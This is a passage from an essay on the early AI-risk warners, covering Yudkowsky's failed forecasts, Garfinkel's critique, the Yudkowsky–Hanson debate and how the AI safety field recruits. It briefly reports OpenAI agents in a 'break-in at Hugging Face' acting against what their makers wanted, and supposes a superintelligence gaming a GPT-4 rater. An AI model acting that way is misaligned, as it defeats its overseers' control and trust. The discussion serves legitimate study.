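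The forecast shaped what Yudkowsky did next. The institute's founders hurried to build a superintelligence partly because they trusted it to be moral and partly because, according to the plan, they had to "outrace nanotechnology". Yudkowsky's target for building an AI that could improve itself was 2010, and preferably 2005, though he described this as a deadline and not the most likely date. He also sketched fallbacks, including survival stations in space and an "Australian Backup Initiative" to preserve AI research through a nuclear war.

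### The date of the singularity

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, an email he wrote at 17 to someone *Fortune* had interviewed, put the singularity at about 2025. His reasoning was mostly arithmetic:

1. The human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations a second, and the computers of 1996 performed about 10^12. Computers therefore had to become 100,000 times as powerful, which takes about 17 doublings.
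2. Computing power doubles every 18 months, so 17 doublings take about 25 years.
3. Once computers do the research, they double their power every 18 months as they themselves experience time. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes nine, the next four and a half, and so on. These periods add up to three years, after which computing power is, on paper, infinite.

He told the recipient that these arguments were "actually totally implausible", because a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world after four days of doubling. The singularity did not arrive in 2025, but AI was advancing very quickly by then, and 2025 was easily the best of his early dates.

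He soon abandoned it for a worse one. In January 2001 a member of a mailing list remarked, quite cheerfully, that Yudkowsky's date kept getting closer. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, replied that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". He gave several reasons:

- He used to imagine the whole human race joining its computers together to build the AI. Since then he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary machines.
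- He had cut his estimate of the computing power required by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He reasoned that neurons are very slow, so the brain needs huge numbers of them to do what a fast chip could do in sequence.
- Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected.
- He had started to ask when he needed to act if he wanted to act before the singularity.

The final reason suggests 2008 was partly a planning date, which makes it a little less embarrassing as a forecast. But he also plainly believed he knew how to build a mind.

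### An AI built by the institute

In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute expected its own "final-stage AI" to exceed human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The same passage called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky later said that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened the range until the singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside it. The prediction failed even with the wider range.

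In his plan, he estimated that the project could start with about $100,000 and run for three years on $300,000. One programmer would work on a new programming language, Flare, while he worked on the AI's core. He didn't expect two people to finish the job. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems nobody could realistically solve in any other language, but little came of it. In 2005 he still thought a very small team could succeed with the latest version of his theory of intelligence, if its members were brilliant.

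The systems that did arrive owe little or nothing to this work. That is worse than getting a date wrong, because it means he also misjudged the quality of his own ideas.

Other people in his circle had similar hopes. *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, a guide for people who wanted to bring the singularity about, gave 2005 to 2010 as the nearest predictions and around 2030 as the more conservative ones. Some early forecasters were less impatient. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, recalled saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he stood by those dates. Bostrom made the case in 1998 for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century, and Shane Legg long gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. These forecasts are still open, and they look much more plausible now than they did in 2010.

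### Garfinkel's list

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Bostrom's institute, set these failures beside some later ones. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, was responding to the "death with dignity" announcement, which had frightened many newcomers. Garfinkel took the danger seriously himself, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits. But he thought people were relying too much on Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and he offered six examples of overconfidence:

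1. Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would soon cause extinction by default.
2. He thought his small team had a substantial chance of building human-level AI by about 2010.
3. He was very confident that AI would leap ahead suddenly, in one place and without much computing power.
4. He treated the early arguments for AI risk as almost decisive. He recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50 per cent in the early 2010s, when, in Garfinkel's view, the arguments still had crucial gaps.
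5. He relied on "coherence arguments", the mathematics behind Omohundro's claim that a capable machine will act as if it were maximising a single quantity. Critics such as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reply that almost any behaviour can count as maximising something, so the theorem reveals little about what a machine will do.
6. He had apparently never acknowledged this record in public or explained what he had learned from it.

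Garfinkel considered only the forecasts about nanotechnology and building AI to be clear failures. He called his examples "cherry-picked" and thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that he would later want to correct something.

After the discussion, he explained more fully how he had chosen his examples. A few years earlier he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had come away thinking that a dramatic and confident belief guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career. When he wrote the post, he realised that he couldn't show that his examples were representative, so he dropped that claim. He admitted that he should have told readers all this. He also admitted that he had barely weighed the failures against Yudkowsky's achievements, which left his main conclusion poorly supported. He said he might remove the coherence example, but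 he still believed that the record showed a bias towards dramatic predictions.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, strongly disliked the post. He compared the nanotechnology forecast to a schoolboy's essay, and said that at school he had thought any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. He also said that he could write a more damaging post about any other leading effective altruist, and that he agreed with Yudkowsky about most of the disputed examples. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

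His point about age is partly fair. Most people's opinions at twenty are lost, and Yudkowsky's survive because he published them. But as Garfinkel answered, few young people start an organisation and spend years working on the claims in a school essay. Youth also doesn't explain the later examples, since Yudkowsky was 29 when he debated Hanson and in his mid-thirties when he relied on coherence arguments.

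As another commenter pointed out, disowning the early writings can't remove the forecasts from Yudkowsky's track record either. It could show that he had learned something, though. Habryka found some evidence of this in an imaginary dialogue that Yudkowsky published in 2021, in which he teases "a certain teenaged futurist" who had expected nanotechnological war before 2015 and transcendent AI in 2020. He partly excuses the teenager by saying that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on their forecasts. Yet the young Yudkowsky was far too confident even though he already had the right method. *The Plan to Singularity* contains a probability distribution for nanotechnology, and he wrote there that people should express beliefs "in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties".

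The complaint about selection is the strongest. Nobody can estimate how often a person is right from a list of their mistakes, and Yudkowsky has had successes. In discussions with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in 2021 and 2022, he gave at least a 16 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Christiano gave 8 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced such results in July 2025. One success doesn't prove much, but a list of failures such as Garfinkel's would exclude it.

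The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made any big claims. He called a mixed record "the price of entry" for breaking new ground. This is a good defence of Yudkowsky's originality, but it gives little support to his figure of 99 per cent.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

The most important disputed example comes from Yudkowsky's debate in late 2008 with Robin Hanson, the economist with whom he shared a blog. They disagreed about whether AI would "foom", their word for improving itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

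Yudkowsky thought a small team might discover a few deep insights and write a program smart enough to rewrite itself. He liked the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for this scenario. Hanson expected progress to come from many people's small improvements adding up, and thought machines would need vast amounts of knowledge.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company whose tools helped it make better tools, which helped it make even better ones. In theory, such a company ought to take over the economy. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, planned something like this in the 1960s. His laboratory produced remarkable work, but it never outpaced the rest of the world, because other people's innovations mattered too.

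Yudkowsky replied with evidence that intelligence might need only a few insights. The human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the design of the brain can't be very long. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no science, so a small change in design can make an enormous difference. And natural selection, a simple process, produced people. Garfinkel treats these arguments as part of the 2008 debate, but according to the contents list of the collected debate, the pages he cites are from a live debate that Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson held in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky was therefore still making this case a year before the ImageNet result.

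Garfinkel has a good answer to the point about the genome, which is that a program can be short and still need enormous computing power to run. Engineers can describe a modern neural network in relatively little code, but they need data centres to train it. Yudkowsky was right that the program might be short, but that didn't put the project within reach of a few people in a basement.

Garfinkel is less fair about speed. He writes that Yudkowsky found it plausible that economic output would grow by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 100 billion billion) in little more than a week. But Hanson had introduced that figure, and according to Garfinkel's own footnote, Yudkowsky answered that it didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected "some number of years" of work to reach a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement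 on the way to nanotechnology. That forecast is still extreme, but less absurd than the one in Garfinkel's main text.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives progress? | A few deep insights | Many small improvements and a lot of knowledge | Closer to Hanson: data and computing power mattered hugely |
| Who gets there? | Probably one small project | Many contributors across the economy | Closer to Hanson: several huge companies, close together |
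| How general are the systems? | One design learns almost anything | Collections of specialised skills and knowledge | Closer to Yudkowsky |
| Which approach works? | Carefully designed code | Copying human brains; he also praised Cyc | Neither |
| How sudden is it? | A leap past a critical point | Fast growth that many share | Gradual so far |

Cyc was Douglas Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts by hand. In 1999 Yudkowsky had called an earlier program of Lenat's, Eurisko, the best existing example of an AI that could improve itself. The two sides admired different Lenat projects, and neither led to the systems of the 2020s.

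Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how to judge their debate. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in a few days, without human games, and surpassed the version that had beaten a world champion. Yudkowsky counted this in his favour because a simple general design had surpassed years of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that success at one board game was little evidence of whether a single system could do everything.

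Other people have had trouble scoring it too. Habryka first wrote that Christiano thought Hanson's predictions had turned out particularly badly. He then corrected himself and wrote that Christiano thought Hanson had done better on how suddenly AI would advance and how much competition there would be.

Habryka still expects a sudden leap, and nobody can rule one out while people are still needed to build the next model. But Garfinkel reads Yudkowsky as also expecting AI to have very little effect on the world before the leap, and that prediction has already failed. Yudkowsky also argued that the distance between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so a machine would cross it almost at once. Language models took years to get from clumsy paragraphs to research mathematics, and during that time they excelled at some tasks while failing badly at others.

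### Doubts about neural networks

In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that creating an AI would take a tremendous amount of brilliant coding, not "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He also rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of knowledge would be enough. Companies later built ChatGPT largely from a few simple principles, a lot of hardware and a lot of text.

He later revised his estimate of the work required, first to what a small private team could manage and then to the brain in a basement. Researchers instead spent billions of dollars scaling up a fairly simple method, which none of these views had allowed for.

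In blog posts from 2007 and 2008, he scorned people who expected neural networks to become intelligent because brains contain neurons. He compared them to inventors who thought a machine would fly if it had feathers. The criticism was fair, since a resemblance doesn't explain how anything works. But the people who bet on neural networks were right, even if some of them had poor reasons.

He also disliked neural networks because their makers cannot read what a network has learned, which makes its goals hard to check. This worry has held up far better than his doubts about what the networks could do. Their success makes the situation worse from his point of view, because he thought they were the least safe method.

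### Barnett and the meaning of a wish

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that language models had also undermined part of the case that AI is dangerous. His LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, started from the idea that human values are very hard to specify, which Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom had often used.

In Yudkowsky's best-known illustration, from 2007, a machine grants wishes by making a chosen outcome happen. A man's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he wishes for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. He could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries. He would have to keep adding conditions, because he cares about far more than he could ever write down.

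Barnett's argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The early writers thought it would be difficult to produce a usable description of what people value, one that could tell good outcomes from bad ones.
2. GPT-4 can do this about as well as most people. Anyone who describes the explosion to it will learn that this is not what the man wanted.
3. Engineers can call on that judgement directly, for example to rate another system's plans, without waiting for a superintelligence.
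4. So this part of the problem turned out to be easier than the early writers expected, and they should say so.

Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people. He argued that an accurate picture of the world helps with any goal, so a capable machine will acquire one, and it will include what people like. The difficulty was making the machine want the same things. His colleague Rob Bensinger had drawn this distinction in a 2013 LessWrong post titled *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, and Bostrom made the same point the following year. Both were writing years before GPT-4, so the distinction was not invented to explain it away.

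Barnett anticipated this reply and said explicitly that he was not accusing MIRI of thinking that AI would fail to understand human values. His claim was about the difficulty of getting a description of those values into a form people could use, which he thought the early writers had presented as a serious obstacle in its own right.

He seems to be right about that much. The story of the burning building is about how hard it is to state a wish, and a reader in 2010 could easily have concluded that this was the main problem. Today a person can describe the fire to a chatbot in two sentences, and it will infer the rest of what they want. Anyone who learned about AI risk from the story should be somewhat less worried than before.

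But the larger argument could still be right. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that a system can give an excellent answer about what its makers want and then do something else. Yudkowsky's objection to Bill Hibbard's plan to have machines recognise smiles also still applies. GPT-4 is a far better judge of human happiness than a smile detector, but a superintelligence optimising for high ratings from GPT-4 might find some strange outcome that it rates highly and people would hate. Nobody knows how reliable such a judge would be, because there is no superintelligence to test it with.

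The dispute is hard to settle because the early writers made both points, often in the same essay, and seldom said how much of their pessimism came from each. If most of it came from the difficulty of stating human values, GPT-4 should have made them noticeably more hopeful. Yudkowsky maintains that hardly any of it came from that difficulty.

### The Extropians

Others in Yudkowsky's circle also expected too much of nanotechnology. The Extropians, whose mailing list he joined as a teenager, hoped for nanotechnology, greatly extended lives and minds copied into computers, none of which has arrived. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, has assessed the Extropians' record, and Matthews cites that assessment in his apology.

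They did better with digital money. Several people on the list, including Nick Szabo and Hal Finney, worked on the ideas behind cryptocurrency, and Finney received the first bitcoin payment in 2009.

The early warners' record matters because they expected several technologies, including AI, to transform the world, and they used similar reasoning about all of them. They extended a trend, looked for a physical law that would stop it, and found none. In 2000, someone who trusted Yudkowsky's circle would have worried about nanotechnology first. If a group makes half a dozen enormous predictions and one comes true, an observer who remembers only that one will think too highly of the group's method.

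Some members may have understood computers better than chemistry, so the failed predictions don't mean the success with AI was a fluke. But those failures are a reason to check which of a person's predictions came true before trusting the method behind them all.

### Whether insiders hide the failures

Most of the original texts are still publicly available online, including copies of Yudkowsky's plan and the old mailing lists. Yudkowsky added a note to the plan admitting that much of it had become obsolete within months, though he attributed this to progress in understanding AI and treated the old strategy as a possible fallback. Habryka counted it in Yudkowsky's favour that nobody links prominently to the disowned essays any more. Not linking to them is reasonable if the aim is to avoid misleading people about his present views, but it also means that few newcomers will come across them.

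The Singularity Institute, whose own predicted dates for AI were in doubt, helped researchers study failed forecasts. Two people there, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, helped compile the databases of AI predictions that Armstrong and Sotala used. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that experts' dates for AI differed from those of non-experts, or that the dates were converging.

Garfinkel's post appeared on the effective altruists' main forum, where hundreds of members could read and argue with it. One commenter was surprised that it didn't break the forum's rules, though others said banning such posts would be much worse. Garfinkel reported that newcomers in particular tended not to know about the failed predictions. Insiders therefore discuss the failures quite freely, but the story told to outsiders in profiles and interviews usually begins after those failures.

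Yudkowsky seems to have learned to be wary of dates. In the 2021 dialogue he called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and would say only that his behaviour implied even odds of advanced AI well before 2050. This is understandable after his experience in 2001, but it makes his predictions harder to score. He has made at least one clear exception, a 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

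### When prophecy fails

Critics who compare AI safety to a doomsday cult often cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and their assistants joined the group under false pretences to see what would happen when the flood didn't come.

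The believers waited through the night until Martin received a message that their faith had saved the world. Those who had avoided publicity then began calling newspapers and looking for converts. *When Prophecy Fails* explains this with Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict and try to reduce it. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can reduce the discomfort by admitting the mistake, but this is painful. Finding new believers is easier, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people hold it.

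In 2025 Thomas Kelly published a very different account in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*, based on newly opened papers from Festinger's archive. According to Kelly, Martin took back the prophecy, and the group broke up and stopped trying to win converts. He also found that the researchers had interfered heavily by inventing psychic messages and, in Riecken's case, posing as a spiritual authority. Riecken later admitted he had helped bring about the events of the final night. Kelly concludes that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it.

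Martin later led another spiritual group under the name Sister Thedra, so she hadn't given up on messages from beyond. But one small group that its observers kept prodding was never strong evidence about how people behave after a failed prophecy, and it is much weaker evidence now. A critic who cites Festinger to argue that AI safety people must have doubled down is relying on a study that may not have shown that believers do this.

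Yudkowsky's history doesn't fit Festinger's pattern very well. There was no particular night when nanotechnology was supposed to destroy the world and didn't. He had disowned his early writings well before 2010, and around 2003 he turned against his own plan to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, a major reversal for the founder of an institute. Less charitably, he kept expecting a catastrophe but changed its cause. Both descriptions are accurate, and they don't show whether he learned from a mistake or would always have expected the end of the world.

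## What the story does for identity and recruitment

People in AI safety believe something frightening that most other people don't act on. The lone-warner story gives them a reason not to be discouraged, since most people didn't listen to the lone warner either. The story may hold existing members together and also attract new ones, but these are separate effects, because a story that pleases veterans can easily bore or annoy outsiders.

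### How members use the story

The simplest use is to mark who belongs. Mowshowitz's phrase "those who know" divides the world into people who understand the danger and people who don't yet. The title of Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in a publication about AI politics, makes a similar division, although the article wants the two groups to work together. ("Normies" is slang for ordinary people.)

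Members can also take pride in past ridicule. Someone who put up with jokes about killer robots in 2010 held the view when it brought little status or money. That is good evidence that they were sincere but poor evidence that they were right, since Yudkowsky was just as sincere when he was wrong about nanotechnology. Because the field was tiny before 2015, most of its current members take pride in ridicule they did not face themselves.

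The story probably matters most when a new critic appears. A member who remembers Andrew Ng's joke about Mars may take the next sceptic for another Ng. Sometimes this is fair, because some sceptics repeat objections that Bostrom answered in 2014. But Kaveh's doubts about how a machine could move enough material around the world have nothing to do with Ng's joke, and anyone who dismisses the two together learns nothing from Kaveh. If members think ridicule shows they are ahead of their time and agreement shows events have proved them right, no reaction from outsiders can count against them.

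Members don't always react so defensively. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a study of the community from a critical distance, describes a culture that fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge. When someone shared the paper on LessWrong, one reader complained about its large blocks of text and couldn't find the main point. The person who shared it apologised and explained that someone else had written it. The exchange was friendly, but it was about formatting rather than the paper's argument.

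A group that is proud of its strange ideas may still dislike other people's. *The Seeker's Game*, a set of vignettes about life in the San Francisco Bay Area, describes a man called Adrian who got weird looks at parties for bringing up subjects such as global consciousness. The people around him had been laughed at themselves, but that hadn't made them especially patient. Adrian fits in better now that he is more reserved. He thinks by free association and metaphor, and feels pressure to hide this because it doesn't match LessWrong's norms of reasoning. A vignette can't show how common his experience is, and there may be good reasons to spend less time on global consciousness than on AI.

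### Charismatic authority

The sociologist Max Weber's *Economy and Society* (1922) describes three grounds on which people accept authority. People may obey a king because their ancestors did, or an official because the rules give the official power to decide. They may also follow someone because they believe that person has extraordinary gifts, which Weber called charisma. A charismatic leader in his sense can be shy or abrasive, as long as followers recognise the gift. But the leader has to keep proving it, and a prophet who fails for long enough will lose his followers.

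Yudkowsky had no degree and no position that carried authority outside his own institute. Readers who trusted his judgement did so because his essays convinced them that he thought unusually well. Bostrom had a doctorate and ran an Oxford institute, so strangers could defer to him as they would to any other academic. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, for which Euan McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts, the researcher Alex Turner worried about "hero worship" of the field's leading thinkers.

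Weber's idea helps to explain why vindication matters so much in the lone-warner story. A follower can take the break-in at Hugging Face as proof of Yudkowsky's gift, which then seems a reason to trust him on other questions too. Someone interested only in the argument would treat the break-in as evidence about AI agents and would still want separate evidence for Yudkowsky's 99 per cent figure.

Weber didn't expect charisma to last. Followers eventually want steady incomes, and personal devotion then gives way to offices and rules, a process he called routinisation. Much of AI safety has been through this process. A researcher who joins the field in 2026 is likely to have a manager and a contract, and may never have read the Sequences. Charisma therefore describes the circle around LessWrong in 2010 better than it describes the field today. Even in 2010, it wouldn't describe readers who checked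 Yudkowsky's arguments for themselves and thought they were good.

### An unfinished story

The sociologist Francesca Polletta studied how social movements use stories in *It Was Like a Fever* (2006). Her title comes from the black students who sat down at whites-only lunch counters in the American South in 1960. Organisers had often planned the sit-ins, and many of the students already had ties to civil rights groups, but the students described the sit-ins as spontaneous, something that spread like a fever.

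By telling the story this way, the students presented the protests as their own and not their elders', and as something that could break out at any college. Polletta did not think they were simply forgetful or dishonest. She argued that stories often work because they leave things unexplained, and listeners become involved by having to fill in the gaps.

People who tell the lone-warner story leave out similar things. The headline version of Evan Hubinger's story, for example, omits the fellowships and donations that helped his warning spread. A student who hears only that version could think a laptop and a good argument are enough to reach millions of people. The story is also vague about what the early warners were right about. Someone who fears unemployment and someone who fears extinction can both agree that "they were right", and may not discover how much they disagree until they have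 to write a list of demands together.

The story is also unfinished. The machines have become powerful, but the catastrophe hasn't happened, so a newcomer can still join the few who saw it in time and perhaps help prevent it. The appeal of this role plausibly explains how the story could recruit people, but evidence that it does is much harder to find.

### How people found the field

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the very long-run future and includes AI safety. It invited people whom its staff or advisers considered especially promising. Each respondent had to explain how they had come to this work by answering the question "What is your 'origin story'?"

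In Open Philanthropy's survey of how people first encountered these ideas, 79 of the 217 respondents (36 per cent) did so at least partly through someone they knew. No single person had introduced more than two of them. Other respondents found the ideas through the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a university class, or the popular blog Wait But Why, which based a post about superintelligence on Bostrom's and Kurzweil's work. Some started with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky that could introduce readers to the pleasure of seeing what others miss, since its young hero out-reasons most of the adults around him.

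Half of the respondents had heard of the ideas by the age of 20, and half had heard of them by about 2015. Russell and Hawking had signed the open letter from Puerto Rico by then. The respondents took the survey two years before ChatGPT came out, so few of them can have joined because events had proved anyone right about language models. If the story attracted them, it must have been an earlier version, in which the warners had not yet been proved right.

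Open Philanthropy also asked people to name up to four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. About 62 per cent of the 867 answers, such as a supportive family or an altruistic temperament, were not particular people, organisations, pieces of writing or meeting places connected with the movement. Among the rest, organisations received about 40 per cent of the credit, specific people 30 per cent, books and other writings 15 per cent, and groups and discussion sites 10 per cent.

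The founders' writings still did well. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Eli Rose, who ran the survey, listed the influences that scored highly on several measures. They included Yudkowsky's works, Bostrom's works, Bostrom's institute, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and the works of Peter Singer, a philosopher best known for writing about poverty and animals. In a separate question about 34 named influences, none received more than a tenth of the total credit.

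The survey has serious limits. Rose points out that it mostly collected success stories, so it includes little about people the movement put off. Respondents were recalling events from years earlier, and they were answering a major funder that could see who had said what. Many of them had chosen work other than AI safety.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a broader survey of effective altruists from the same year, had about ten times as many respondents. Of those who had become involved that year, 17.1 per cent first heard of the movement from a personal contact, 16.5 per cent from 80,000 Hours and 15.2 per cent from podcasts. Most of the podcast listeners named Sam Harris, who had interviewed the philosopher Will MacAskill and publicly pledged to give to charity. Many of them were probably attracted by the charitable giving and learned about AI later, if at all.

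### Friends, arguments, jobs and money

No study separates the lone-warner story's effect on recruitment from other influences. Open Philanthropy's categories can't do this, because people can hear the story through any of them. A friend who recommends *Superintelligence* might add that everyone laughed at Bostrom, and the new reader might later credit the friend, the book or the argument rather than the story.

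A researcher could test the story's effect on recruitment fairly cheaply. One group of students would read an argument for AI risk on its own, and another would read the same argument with a short history of the people who first made it and how others treated them. A third could get a history that included Wiener, I. J. Good and the failed forecasts about nanotechnology. The researcher would compare how many students in each group signed up for a course and how many were still attending months later.

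Jobs clearly matter to people entering AI safety. In *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, 61 people described their plans after an introductory course on AI safety, and the vast majority planned to look for a job, an internship or a fellowship. But people who have come to fear extinction also need a salary, so these plans don't show whether the fear or the interest in a job came first.

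Ahmed and her co-authors use an imaginary computer science student to show how these influences combine. The student wants to think about the ethics of the technology, joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online forums, takes a job building language models, and only then notices how much one community has shaped these decisions. The researchers attribute the community's growth to forums, careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They also stress funding, particularly the grants that Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund made in 2022 before his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt.

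The student in this example doesn't need to believe that anyone was a lone warner, because friends and a career would be enough. The story could still help the student explain the choice to a sceptical parent or turn down a better-paid job, though this is a guess.

### An account from 2026

The EA Forum writer frightened by the July break-in was already working for an AI safety organisation, which had made a video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, the writer recalls putting the chance of doom at 5 to 15 per cent, mostly by gut feeling, and scoffing "smugly" at the idea that an AI would escape during a laboratory test.

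The writer now appears in the story as one of the people who scoffed, which they blame on a lack of technical understanding and on wanting an emotionally tolerable view. They feel scared, but also clearer and more confident that their work is worthwhile. They still expect most of the world to be here in fifty years, but no longer think this will happen by default.

The writer was moved by the behaviour of OpenAI's agents and by the company's failure to understand or disclose it. The history of who had been laughed at played no obvious part. One person who replied described the same gap between what they believed and what they felt, and said that METR's report on Anthropic had closed it. Both already accepted much of the argument, so the events seem to have strengthened an existing commitment. Matthews, an outsider in 2015, gave more credit to people whose judgement he had come to admire.

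### What the story costs

A group that remembers being right when nearly everyone else was wrong may rely too heavily on whoever was right first. Four of McLean's interviewees thought many people in AI safety don't think enough for themselves. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realising it. Jamie Bernardi thought deference had become more dangerous as the field gained influence over policy, because mistakes by a few thinkers could now affect laws.

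Relying on reputation is easier when nobody checks the results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. The sample is small, and Navaie judged all the papers alone. But nine of the ten openly discussed their own limitations, which doesn't suggest a field of uncritical followers.

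Suspicion of outsiders is another drawback. Eight of McLean's 17 interviewees called the field too insular. Some thought it dismissed researchers who work on discrimination and other present harms, or ignored the social sciences. Others complained about jargon such as "p(doom)" (a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe). Holly Elmore, an activist who wants to pause AI development, suspected that rationalists had kept their circle small on purpose, to avoid people they considered stupid.

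*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises similar complaints from outside scholars, who say that AI safety's ties to effective altruism and rationalism produce people who think alike and shut out other voices. The paper acknowledges that the field has since become broader. It also cites Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who found that some researchers in both AI safety and AI ethics attack the other field, some ignore it, some work alongside it without much contact, and some try to build connections.

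The lone-warner story gives people in AI safety one more reason not to ask outsiders for advice, if they believe that outsiders had their chance to listen in 2010. But it can't be the main cause of the field's jargon or its growth through friends, since most academic fields have jargon and most new ones grow this way.

### Arguing with the founders

People in AI safety often criticise their founders. In McLean's interviews, nine people objected to the field's reliance on abstract theory, particularly the arguments in Yudkowsky's Sequences and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Turner criticised Bostrom's warning that training a machine by reward would make it care about the reward itself. Turner thought this might happen with some systems, but that the claim was "entirely mistaken" as a general rule.

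Many of the interviewees also criticised MIRI. Two thought it had relied too much on idealised models of reasoning machines. Ajeya Cotra thought researchers such as those at MIRI had been too secretive about their results. Hubinger defended the institute, saying that no highly capable general-purpose models existed to experiment on when it did most of its theoretical work.

This is hard to reconcile with simple hero worship. So is Open Philanthropy's survey, in which organisations and writings associated with the rationalists drew negative responses more often than others, even though some of the rationalist-associated ones had done respondents a lot of good overall.

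The interviews can't settle the matter, however. McLean deliberately looked for senior people with a range of opinions, who are the least likely to defer to anyone. He approached some members of MIRI, but none were available, so the interviews include criticism of the institute but no reply from its staff. Everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. People may disagree strongly with Yudkowsky about theory and still share his view of which question matters most.

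Experienced researchers probably argue with the founders while many newcomers defer to them, which was Garfinkel's worry when he listed Yudkowsky's failed forecasts.

### Widening the movement

In March 2026, a group called Stop the AI Race held a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Transformer described them as mostly men and nearly all white, with signs that only insiders would understand. Meanwhile, an NBC News poll found that voters' overall view of AI was more negative than their view of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

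Transformer blames the gap on insularity, which it traces to the belief that "a small group of very smart people can save the world" without help or permission from anyone else. For years, members preferred long blog posts and private meetings to public campaigns because they worried, with good reason, that publicity might start a race to build the thing they feared. The article concedes that Bostrom's best-seller partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

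But their silence left room for others. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports the AI industry, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. On the other side, populist politicians and people who oppose data centres near their homes have led much of the public reaction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that campaigners should start with what people already feel, such as fear for their jobs. He adds that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

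Many in AI safety have worried that a broader campaign would lead to laws that don't address extinction. This could happen, since a union that joined over jobs might be satisfied with a law that protected jobs and did nothing about superintelligence. But an independent audit or a limit on autonomous agents could help with both problems, and few laws will address extinction if only a few hundred people march about it.

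The article also suggests that the lack of a broad movement may have contributed to violence. On 10 April someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a twenty-year-old man who had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on a chat server run by the activist group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's theory is that frightened and angry people need a political outlet, and that the community raised the alarm before building one. This is plausible, but one arrest is too little evidence to test it, and large movements have had violent members too.

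Newcomers who want to help sometimes find it hard to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 13 people who had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and operations. They described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. The university groups that recruited many earlier members also drew on a narrow pool. In Open Philanthropy's survey, about half of the influence that respondents credited to university groups came from those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard.

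The lone-warner story may be of little use with a wider public. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme for people who make videos and other content about AI safety, told Transformer that outside Silicon Valley and Washington the usual response to the community is "Who are you guys?" People who have never heard of Yudkowsky did not laugh at him in 2010, so they have no reason to feel they owe him a hearing. They might join a campaign about their jobs or their children. The people who have been in the field since the beginning would then be a small minority and have to accept some decisions they thought were wrong.

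## Whether having warned early earns authority now

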